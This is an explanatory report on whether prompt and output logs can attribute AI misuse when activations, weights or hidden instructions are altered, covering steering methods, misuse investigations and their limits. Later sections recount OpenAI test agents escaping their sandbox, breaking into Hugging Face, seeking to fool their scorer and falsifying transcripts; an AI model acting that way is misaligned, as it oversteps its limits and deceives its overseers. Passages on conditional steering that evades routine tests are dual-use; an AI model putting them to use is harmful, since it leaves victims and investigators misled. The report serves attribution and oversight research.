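# Whether prompt and output logs are enough to attribute AI misuse when a model's internals can be altered

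## What attribution asks, and how a model's internals can be altered

Attributing AI misuse means showing which person, organisation and part of a technical system caused a harmful output. Investigators usually start from the prompt and output log, which records the text sent to a model, the text returned, the account, the time and the model's name. Such a log might be enough if a chatbot's reply depended only on the user's words. But the organisation that runs the chatbot can also add instructions the user never sees, replace the original model with a modified one, or alter the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers call this last method activation steering, and it adds no words to the prompt.

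Suppose a firm sells budgeting software with a built-in assistant. A customer tells the assistant she has £5,000 she will not need for two years and asks where to keep it. The assistant mentions savings accounts, then recommends a scheme that promises a guaranteed return of 2% a month and gives the scheme's web address. The scheme is a fraud, and she loses the money. The firm's log records her question, the reply, her account number, the time and the model's name. Her question does not mention the scheme. The assistant uses an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, and the firm runs it on servers rented from a cloud company.

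### Account, organisation, component

Investigators of computer intrusions faced a similar difficulty long before chatbots. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin separates three answers to who is responsible: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party that bears ultimate responsibility. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas owned by Karen, who is 84. George has taken control of it from a keyboard in Greece, and he belongs to a Russian criminal group whose leader has a friend in Russian intelligence. Technical records lead most easily to Karen. An internet address points to a machine but doesn't show who was typing, and the internet provider may share one address among many customers or keep its records only briefly.

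Attributing misuse of an AI system includes identifying which account sent the request and which person was using that account. The log is usually enough to identify the account, but it contains only clues about the person.

Another question is which organisation is answerable. The developer trains the model, and the operator runs it for users. A single company often does both, but in the savings case the answerable organisation could be the developer that published the weights, the firm that operates the assistant, or the cloud company that owns the machines.

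Attribution also involves identifying which component of the serving system produced the harmful part of the reply. The serving system is everything between the user's request and the reply, including the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists what can shape a reply: the original weights, later training on examples and on people's preferences, hidden instructions, retrieved documents, changes to activations, changes to output probabilities, and the settings for choosing each word. Someone who sees only the replies sees the combined effect of all of these. Identifying the component narrows down who could be responsible. Anyone on the internet might plant a document for the assistant to retrieve, but only someone with access to the firm's servers can steer the model running on them.

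Lin also separates accident from malice, and reserves attribution mostly for incidents in which investigators have found foul play. Establishing foul play first is hard with a language model, because sabotage and bad training can produce the same sentence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Nobody had attacked the model, and OpenAI tentatively suggested that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Even a developer with full access to its own system can be unsure of the cause, so an outside investigator with only a log should expect to be unsure too.

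### How a model turns text into a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are the numbers the developer set during training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. The model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the weights and the text so far to compute a new list of numbers for that token, called its activations. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving system then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies even if nobody interferes.

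Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 27 billion weights and 62 layers, and each activation is a list of 5,376 numbers, according to *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* by Ramp Labs, the experimental group of the expense-management company Ramp. Across all layers, that comes to about 333,000 numbers per token. Serving software ordinarily discards them when the reply is complete, so an investigator who arrives a week later finds the text but not the activations that produced it.

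Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, matter for any record that investigators have to trust. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same hash, so a matching hash is good evidence that a file is unchanged. A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key, who uses that key to compute the signature. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Neither tool shows that a record is true, because a false log entry signed by the firm's staff will still pass the check.

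### The steering rule

Steering acts on the activations between layers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the usual form of it, for one chosen layer, as

$$\tilde{r}_i = F(\tilde{r}_{<i}, s_i) + \lambda v$$

Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $F$ is the model's ordinary computation with its weights held fixed. The vector $v$ has as many entries as the activation, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The tilde marks an activation that includes steering, so $\tilde{r}_{<i}$ is the steered activations at all earlier positions. The new activation equals the one the model would compute from its already steered history, plus $\lambda$ times $v$. Each addition affects the computation for later tokens, and every token generated under steering becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. If an operator removed the vector halfway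 through a reply, the second half would still depend on the steered first half.

The most common way to get a vector is to subtract one average from another. An engineer collects a set of texts $D_+$ that express some concept and a set $D_-$ that do not, runs both through the model, and records the activation at one layer for the last token of each text. Then

$$v = \text{mean activation on } D_+ \; - \; \text{mean activation on } D_-$$

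Ramp Labs built its vectors from about 70 pairs of sentences with the same structure but different topics. One example pairs "I track every receipt and categorize all my expenses" with a sentence about workouts and exercises. Subtracting one side of each pair from the other largely cancels what the sentences share and leaves a direction for expense management. When the engineers added this direction to Gemma and asked about the weather, its answer compared fluctuating temperatures to fluctuating reimbursement cycles.

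A file that changes the assistant's behaviour can be far smaller than the model's weights. A vector for Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 entries, which take up about 11 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the weights take up about 54 gigabytes.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering at different strengths in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At low strengths, each model's lean towards the target concept grew roughly in proportion to the strength, but it levelled off at higher strengths. The models gave the most coherent, relevant answers with almost no steering, and their answers got worse as the strength rose. Ramp Labs saw the same decline in 1,280 test replies, but its severity depended heavily on which layers were steered. With five well-spaced layers, no replies broke down even at the highest strength tested. With twelve adjacent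 late layers and a lower strength, 83% collapsed into repetition or gibberish. Ramp Labs used only four concepts and eight prompts, with a language model as judge, so the percentages will not carry over to other systems. Even so, poorly tuned steering can leave visible signs in the logged text, while well-tuned steering may produce a fluent reply in which only the content is odd.

Mishra and colleagues also note that steering can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

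### Steering beside the other ways to change a reply

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the methods by what they modify. Prompting modifies the input, fine-tuning (further training) modifies the weights, and steering modifies the activations while the model runs. They count reversibility among steering's strengths, since removing the vector restores the original model. Reversibility is also a problem for an investigator, who may examine the firm's model a month after the fraud and find it unaltered.

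A hidden instruction is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, and the model processes the two together. Retrieval similarly adds passages from a database or the web. Whether a log contains this added text depends on where in the serving system the operator records the text. A log of the model's full input would contain the instruction and the passages, but the budgeting firm's log contains only what the customer typed.

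Output probabilities can be changed later, after the model computes them and before the serving system picks a token. In Camargo's notation, a scoring rule $s$ gives each candidate token $w$ a score, and the system multiplies that token's probability by $e^{\lambda s(w)}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If a product's name has a 10% chance of coming next and the rule triples its weight, its chance rises to 25%, and the other candidates remain possible. Camargo uses the term "probability placement" for undisclosed commercial promotion of this kind inside an assistant that looks neutral, and describes it as a possibility, with illustrative numbers. The savings case is similar but involves a crime.

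| Method | What it changes | Adds text that the model reads? | Changes the weight file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Input | Yes | No |
| Retrieved document | Input | Yes | No |
| Steering | Activations | No | No |
| Fine-tuning or editing | Weights | No | Yes |
| Output-probability rule | Probabilities before sampling | No | No |

The line between steering and altered weights is less firm than the table makes it look. A layer of the usual kind multiplies its input $h$ by a grid of weights $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, the bias. Xu and Wu's group point out that adding a steering vector gives

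$$Wh + b + \lambda v = Wh + (b + \lambda v)$$

so steering amounts to using a different bias. Someone could save the sum into the model's files and get the same behaviour with no steering software at all. For an investigator the two routes differ in what a hash can catch. If the intruder saved the vector into the weight file, the hash of that file no longer matches the developer's published version. If the serving software added the vector at run time, the weight file is untouched and its hash matches.

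### Who is able to steer

A customer of a closed API cannot steer the model. An API is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and the company behind a closed one keeps the weights to itself. The customer sends text, perhaps with a few permitted settings, and gets text back. Mishra and colleagues call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, which includes access to the activations. The company's own engineers can steer the model, and Mishra and colleagues cite a safety test in which Anthropic steered its own Claude 4.5.

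Some services have offered steering to customers. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted API for steering two open-weight Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers chose from a catalogue of "features" and turned them up or down, so they did not need to compute vectors themselves. These features were patterns of activation that a second neural network had extracted, and they correspond roughly to concepts such as conciseness. An automatic mode found suitable features and strengths from a short description. Public access had ended by February 2026, when a notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* described the demo interface and API as deprecated. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, still let users steer open models through a web page and an API, with custom vectors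 and a choice of strength. A service like this receives the customer's steering settings with the request, so it could log them beside the prompt.

An operator that runs open weights on rented servers, as the budgeting firm does, has far more freedom. Ramp Labs also worked this way, running Gemma on servers from the cloud company Modal and loading each user's vector after restoring a saved copy of the running model. Google had trained the model, Modal supplied the computing power, Ramp wrote the steering code, and a member of the public picked the concept. A prompt and output log would have pointed to Google through the model's name and to the member of the public through the account, but it would not have shown Modal's part or Ramp's steering code.

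Such an operator no longer has to write the steering code. Many operators serve open models with vLLM, an open-source program that doesn't give access to activations on its own. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this access. The plug-in can save activations without affecting the reply, or change them and so change the reply. IBM's public repository, *vLLM.hook*, includes a steering example that starts with a single command. A configuration file sets the steering method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector, but an individual request can override all four. This complicates an investigation, because one customer's request could run with steering and the next customer's without it, under the same configuration file.

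EasySteer, another free add-on for vLLM, comes with ready-made vectors for eight purposes, from writing style to factual knowledge. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gives London as the capital of the UK but gives Paris when a vector is applied. Steering all 28 layers of a small model reduced the server's output in tokens per second by 6.5% when it handled many long requests at once, and by about 16% when it handled one at a time. A customer using the budgeting assistant would hardly notice the delay. EasySteer can also apply a vector only under set conditions, such as at particular tokens. Goodfire had advertised a similar function with the example of a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. An intruder could use such a condition to alter the budgeting assistant's answers only when somebody asked about savings,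 so routine tests on other subjects would find nothing.

A person running an open-weights model at home can do everything the operator can, on a smaller scale. Xu, Mei and colleagues ran their speed tests on one 48-gigabyte graphics card, and their 1.5-billion-weight model takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Free libraries such as repeng do the same job more slowly. Because this person uses the model without going through anyone else, there may be no log, and if there is one, the suspect wrote it.

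### Six explanations for one reply

For the savings case, this leaves six explanations of the entry in the firm's log.

1. The user's prompt caused it. The logged question is innocent, but the customer, or someone else using the account, may have sent earlier messages that the entry leaves out.
2. A hidden instruction or a retrieved document caused it. There is a real precedent for the instruction: in May 2025 a change to the hidden instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A planted document would point to an outsider, perhaps the fraudsters themselves, who needed only a web page that the assistant would retrieve.
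3. Someone steered the model. That takes access to the serving software or its settings, which suggests an employee, a contractor or an intruder. A rule on output probabilities would take much the same access.
4. Someone altered the weights, by fine-tuning the model on advertisements for the scheme or by replacing the file. This could have happened before the firm ever downloaded it.
5. The model made an ordinary error. Its training text may have included promotions for the scheme, and an unlucky draw in sampling brought one up. Nobody intended the harm, though the firm may still be answerable for it.
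6. The log is false. The assistant may have given a harmless reply that someone later rewrote, or the exchange may never have taken place.

The date the scheme's website went up is not in the log, but it would shift the odds among these explanations. If the site went up after the developer had finished collecting training text, ordinary error becomes very unlikely, since the model could hardly have produced the correct address by chance. Simple steering becomes less likely too. Goodfire's guide to steering advises developers to fine-tune when they want to add new knowledge, because steering features draws on what the model has already learned. A vector for enthusiasm about high returns might make the assistant praise such schemes in general, but it would not supply an address that was missing from the training text. Steering is still possible, because EasySteer also supports vectors that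 an engineer trains on example questions and answers, and that training might get a specific address into the reply.

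## What prompt and output logs have established in real cases

Several published investigations of AI misuse have relied on records much like the budgeting firm's, and some have ended with a named company or suspects. Most of these accounts were written by large AI companies, which keep fuller logs than a small firm would and choose which cases to publish. The published cases therefore probably show logs at their most useful.

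### What each field helps to prove

A typical log entry contains the account, API key, network address, time, model name, prompt and output. An API key is a secret string that a customer's program sends with every request so that the provider knows which account to charge. The budgeting firm's log lacks the key and the network address.

| Field | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
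| Account | Who registered and who pays | Whether that customer sent the request |
| API key | Which credential the sender used | Who else had a copy |
| Network address | Which machine contacted the service | Whether that machine was relaying someone else's traffic |
| Time | The order of events, and matches with other records | Who was at the keyboard |
| Model name | Which model the operator claims to have run | Whether that model, unaltered, wrote the reply |
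| Prompt | What the sender asked for, and often why | What text the operator added |
| Output | What the service returned | What the sender did with it |

One request from a rented server proves very little, but several months of requests from one account can show the sender's working hours, languages and targets. An investigator can also compare the request times with a victim's records.

Prompts can also show intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account run by a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced material for a local radio station. The user told Claude, Anthropic's model, to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to score the station's staff on their articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the user relabelled it in neutral terms and continued.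 The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources.

Prompt and output logs can show whether the user or the model introduced a slant, as well as which account was used. If the model objected and the user found a way around the objection, the slant came from the user rather than from an accident of training or sampling. In a case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified and the user told it to drop the caveats. Someone who saw only the finished article might have blamed the model for inventing facts.

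### From an account to a person

Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. To ban an account, the company only needs to know that the account was used to do harm. Naming the people behind an account is harder, and the better-documented attributions rely partly on evidence from outside the logs.

In the Bangui case, even the first lead came from an outside source, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Its reporting also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. After the tip, Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a Russian influence organisation, and judged that the user was its local media coordinator.

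Anthropic had less outside help investigating a network of about 70 fake news websites. The prompts all specified the same article format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, which suited automatic publishing. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Website records connected the sites to a single account and showed that the domains had been registered from France within ten weeks and that all the sites used shared hosting infrastructure. Anthropic traced the operation to a French digital advertising agency. It could not confirm which clients had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that a government directed the work. In Herbert Lin's terms, Anthropic's attribution went beyond the machine but did not identify the party ultimately responsible.

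Attributions to states are more tentative. Anthropic calls one espionage group GTG-20006 and describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence. One operator was a Russian speaker, and the targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, but that evidence could also fit other Russian groups. The skill of an attack used to give investigators some indication of who was behind it, because only a few states could field large expert teams. Anthropic warns that skill is no longer a reliable clue, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed such a team.

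Anthropic's wording on attribution has shifted in at least one case. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation outright to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its September 2026 report refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" that the company documented in November 2025, the month the earlier report came out.

Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and knew that one was interviewing for a job at a security company, but it does not explain how it knew. The student might have typed these details into the chatbot while preparing for the interview, in which case the prompts alone could have been enough, but this is a guess. Anthropic publishes some of the network addresses and domains from its investigations but keeps the logs private, so outsiders cannot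 verify much of the link between account and person.

### Stolen keys and resold access

When someone uses a stolen API key, the account in the log doesn't identify the person responsible, even if the model is unaltered. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate illicit content on its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. From the logs alone, those customers looked responsible. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft's investigation found that thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

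Microsoft named the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), its members used the stolen keys and custom software to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. They ran reverse proxies, servers that collect requests from many users and pass them on. They connected to Azure from a rented Amazon machine in Virginia, so a network address in Azure's log could have led investigators to that machine and no further.

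In its complaint, Microsoft separates the users by what they generated. It accuses four of making prohibited images, and says three others had unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke the rules. Microsoft knew the first four only by aliases, such as "dazz" and "jorge", and the other three only by the countries where they seemed to live.

The suppliers' names came out through a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) recounts how the company sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group depended on. Members then speculated about one another's identities on channels Microsoft was monitoring. According to one post, a member had leaked his own name on code-sharing sites. Microsoft's lawyers also received emails from suspected members who blamed other members. In February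 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, and accusations from rival criminals are poor evidence without support. The complaint also connects the four to specific code repositories, proxy domains and stolen credentials, which are better evidence. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its actions against cybercrime, reports that the company seized the group's domains. It mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases but none in this one.

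By 2026 criminals routinely traded AI keys, with thieves collecting them, brokers selling them and resellers using them up. Anthropic lists "cover" among the attractions of a stolen key, because the activity is logged as the legitimate owner's. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that the requests blended with the owners' traffic. Investigators examining one of those accounts would have had to separate the hacktivist's requests from the owner's before they could attribute misuse to either.

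Resellers can make logs misleading for both the provider and the buyer. The provider sees many people's requests under one account, and the buyers may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the traffic to a different model, and stole the buyers' credentials. Even a careful buyer's logs would have attributed the other model's replies to Claude.

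### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions with software tools. Some escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had asked them to attack the company.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company used more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack to reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched, but it still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI came forward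 five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The company worked out most of what happened from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, which it matched with its own platform's logs.

OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it to Hugging Face at the time. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and reported that its investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI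 server. The companies therefore made the link by matching the credentials, storage account and server name across their records, without relying on an incriminating prompt.

OpenAI had transcripts, a fuller kind of prompt and output log, that contained the agents' written reasoning and actions, but such records can go unread. OpenAI estimates that the automated monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

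The transcripts were much more useful for working out why the agents had done it. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack.

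Hugging Face had inferred from the attacker's actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's team concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The same commands fit either motive. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions, so the companies and the outside reviewers do not fully agree even with all this text available. METR's reading also has weaknesses, because the team relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to get through the material, and its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

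Part of the cause of the agents' misbehaviour was visible only across many transcripts. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a significant reason that agents began probing their surroundings. A single transcript would show an agent misbehaving on a hard problem, but not that hard problems contributed to the misbehaviour.

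The other fields varied in usefulness. OpenAI could tell which model did what, and found that an unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Credentials were less informative. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal software server, so the login didn't show which agent had used it. The agents had also used Hugging Face customers' credentials that they found exposed online, and an investigator who trusted the account names would have investigated those customers first.

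### No steering case, and why that is weak evidence

None of these investigations attributes a harmful output to steering. Microsoft says Storm-2139 "altered the capabilities" of AI services, but its complaint describes stolen keys and software for bypassing safety guardrails. The case of the reseller that passed off another model as Claude is closer to steering, because a different model answered the buyers' unchanged prompts. But the reseller replaced the whole model rather than altering a model's activations.

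There are reasons to expect no reports of steering misuse even if it happens. The Anthropic and Microsoft cases involved outsiders who used closed models and had no access to the activations. When someone steers an open-weight model on their own servers, no provider monitors the traffic and publishes reports about it. Detection also starts largely from text. Azure's filters, for example, check prompts and outputs for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. A polite recommendation of a fraudulent savings scheme, in answer to an innocent question, might pass all of them. If a customer complained, the firm could easily blame the reply on an ordinary model error, because nothing in the log would suggest another cause.

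A clean record is more reassuring the more likely investigators were to detect steering if it had happened. Suppose that investigators working from text logs would detect it one time in twenty. They would then report no steering in 95% of the cases where it had happened and, barring false alarms, in all of the cases where it had not, so their report would hardly change the odds that steering had occurred. The one-in-twenty figure is illustrative, but the true figure could well be low when the log has no field for steering.

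### Why logs may be enough for customers of closed APIs

There is a good argument that logs are enough to attribute misuse by customers of closed APIs. A customer who cannot reach the model's activations can influence it only by sending requests, all of which the provider receives. If the provider keeps every request, it has a complete record of what that account did to the model, including any permitted settings, such as the steering strengths on a service like Goodfire's. Someone inside the company may have altered the model, but the customer did not do so by a hidden route.

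The provider has to keep the whole request, including earlier messages, uploaded files and settings. If it saved only the last message, it might keep a harmless "yes, go on" and lose the instructions that came before. Even a complete log covers only what the customer did through that service. Anthropic believes that the Bangui operation did most of its planning offline, and the company can no longer see influence campaigns once they go live. Logs also attribute misuse to an account, so if its key was stolen, they correctly identify the account but not the person who used it.

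A full record of the customer's side contains little about the provider's. Microsoft states in its complaint that Azure rewrites every prompt for the image generator DALL·E by default, to make it safer. The model therefore receives a different text from the one the customer wrote, and even on a closed service a log might contain either one.

This gap matters less when the prompt asks for something harmful. If a customer plainly requested illegal images and received them, the log establishes the customer's part, whatever was happening inside the model. An engineer who had weakened the model's refusals might share the blame, but that would not excuse the customer.

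In the savings case, a complete and genuine log of the session would show that the customer never asked for the scheme, which would clear her. It would not rule out misuse by the firm, whose staff could have changed the hidden instructions, the weights or the activations without typing anything into her conversation.

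## Why one log can fit several causes

If the customer never asked for the scheme, an investigator might study the assistant's replies for signs of what caused it. But one mathematical result is that differently built systems can give exactly the same probability to every reply, in which case the replies can't distinguish them. Another is that steering gives a model activations that no prompt would give it. Those activations might reveal steering, but the log records only text.

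### Same probabilities, different systems

Camargo proved the first result for rules that adjust a model's output probabilities. Let $P(w \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $w$ after the text $x$, and let $Q(w \mid x)$ be the probability that somebody would prefer. The proof has one condition: $Q$ can be above zero only for tokens where $P$ is above zero too. With the strength set to 1, the adjustment for each token is

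$$s(w) = \ln \frac{Q(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x)}$$

Multiplying each probability by $e^{s(w)}$, as these rules do, gives

$$P(w \mid x)\, e^{s(w)} = P(w \mid x) \cdot \frac{Q(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x)} = Q(w \mid x)$$

The condition is there because no multiplier can raise a probability of zero.

Suppose the budgeting assistant has written "I would suggest a" and only two tokens can come next, "savings" with probability 0.7 and "guaranteed" with probability 0.3. An intruder who wants probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead can add ln(0.4/0.7), about −0.56, to the model's score for "savings" and ln(0.6/0.3), about 0.69, to its score for "guaranteed". A second firm fine-tunes its model to give 0.4 and 0.6 without any added rule. A customer who put the same question to both assistants a million times would get "guaranteed" about 600,000 times from each. The customer could not tell from the replies which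 firm had a changed serving system and which had a changed model.

An investigator with a log has less evidence than that customer, because the log contains a single draw. The word "guaranteed" was twice as likely under the altered probabilities as under the original ones, so finding it in the log doubles the odds that something had changed. It doesn't change the odds of an added rule versus a fine-tuned model, because both gave the word a probability of 0.6.

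The proof shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that it would be practical. The adjustments depend on the text so far, so a rule that copied another model exactly would need new adjustments at every token, and the operator would probably have to run the other model to find them. A fraudster who wants one web address to appear in one kind of answer can use a much less exact rule.

Camargo writes that the result "extends conceptually" to hidden prompts, retrieval, further training and steering, but argues this without proving it. For steering, the proof does imply that some output-probability rule can reproduce any steered model's probabilities, because the model still gives a probability to each possible next token and those probabilities can serve as $Q$. The converse, that every possible $Q$ has a steering vector that produces it, is false for a single vector at a single layer. In Gemma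 3 27B, such a vector has 5,376 adjustable entries, while the model gives probabilities to about 262,000 tokens. The log in the savings case still can't establish that steering was the cause, because a probability rule could have had the same effect on the reply. Altered weights could too, since adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias.

Altered weights can also stand in for a hidden instruction. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved this for several common model designs. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a grid of weights $W$. Let $z$ be the input without the instruction and $z_C$ the input with it. The weights need to change by

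$$\Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^{\top}}{\|z\|^2}$$

Because $z^{\top} z$ equals $\|z\|^2$, multiplying out gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\, z = Wz + W(z_C - z) = W z_C$$

The altered layer therefore computes from the shorter text what the original layer computed from the longer one. A second adjustment, to a list of scaling factors, accounts for the part of the signal that bypasses these weights. Repeating the procedure layer by layer covers the whole model. In tests on two small Gemma 3 models, the patched model without the prompt gave almost the same probabilities as the original with it.

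This threat is weaker than it sounds because $\Delta W$ depends on $z$, which differs from token to token. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the patch for every token, which meant first running the model with the prompt. One fixed weight file would not reproduce the effect exactly. However, the theorem does imply that a hidden instruction leaves no signature in the output that altered weights could not also produce.

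### Activations identify the prompt

The second result builds on a property of ordinary, unsteered models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective. "Almost surely" means that exceptions are possible but have probability zero, like a random point on a ruler falling at exactly 10 centimetres.

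The theorem covers models that read text from left to right, as chatbots do, with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their calculations must be analytic, which means smooth in a strong sense that excludes kinks and jumps. The theorem also assumes that the developer starts with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then trains the model with a finite number of gradient-descent steps. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the model's errors, and the step sizes must be between 0 and 1.

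Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $r(s;\theta)$ for the last token's activations on prompt $s$. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, define

$$h(\theta) = \| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \|^2$$

$h$ is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, that is, produce the same activations. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which $h$ is above zero, so random starting weights have no chance of making $h$ zero. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the same conclusion holds for all pairs at once. Training could undo this only by mapping a whole region of possible weights onto a set with no volume, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that gradient descent almost surely does not do this.

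They also searched for collisions directly, counting two prompts as a collision if their activations were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion comparisons per search, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

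If activations identify the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. The group's algorithm, SipIt, tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token, then moves to the second position. This works because the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20-token prompts.

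In the budgeting firm's case, the discarded activations therefore held more of the conversation than the log does. Someone with a copy of the model and a full set of unsteered activations could in principle have recovered the customer's question, any hidden instructions and any retrieved passages.

### Why steered activations match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could produce the activations of a steered model. There are finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are scattered points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering moves the activations away from one of these points, and they are very unlikely to land on another.

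They proved three versions of this result. The first assumes that the weights and the steering vector are both drawn at random from continuous distributions. Under that assumption, the probability that a steered activation equals any prompt's unsteered activation is zero. Because training preserves injectivity, they also apply the result to trained models.

A real steering vector, however, isn't random. Engineers usually compute it as the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts, which could in principle produce a match. If one set contains only the text $a$ and the other only the text $b$, the vector is the activation for $a$ minus the activation for $b$. Adding it while the model reads the last token of $b$ then gives exactly the activation for $a$. The second theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two texts in each set. It also assumes that the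 two sets include texts of different lengths, and that neither set has a position where all its texts share the same token.

Mishra and colleagues consider these assumptions true of all practical sets, but the last one is doubtful. Inputs to Llama and Gemma models, for example, normally all begin with the same start-of-text token. The proof as written doesn't cover such inputs, but the theorem may well still hold for them. The proof uses the assumptions only to construct one example of weights for which the steered and natural activations differ, and a different example might work.

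The third theorem covers an engineer who chooses the vector to make the activations match those from some other prompt. This can work at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next, so matching a whole reply would require an event of probability zero at every step.

All three theorems require that the user can send only text. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that GPT-style models can almost always produce any output, given the right input, if the input can be any lists of numbers, including lists that correspond to no token. Finding the right input may be impractical. The budgeting firm's customer could only type. If a service let customers send raw lists of numbers, a log of their words would leave out part of their requests.

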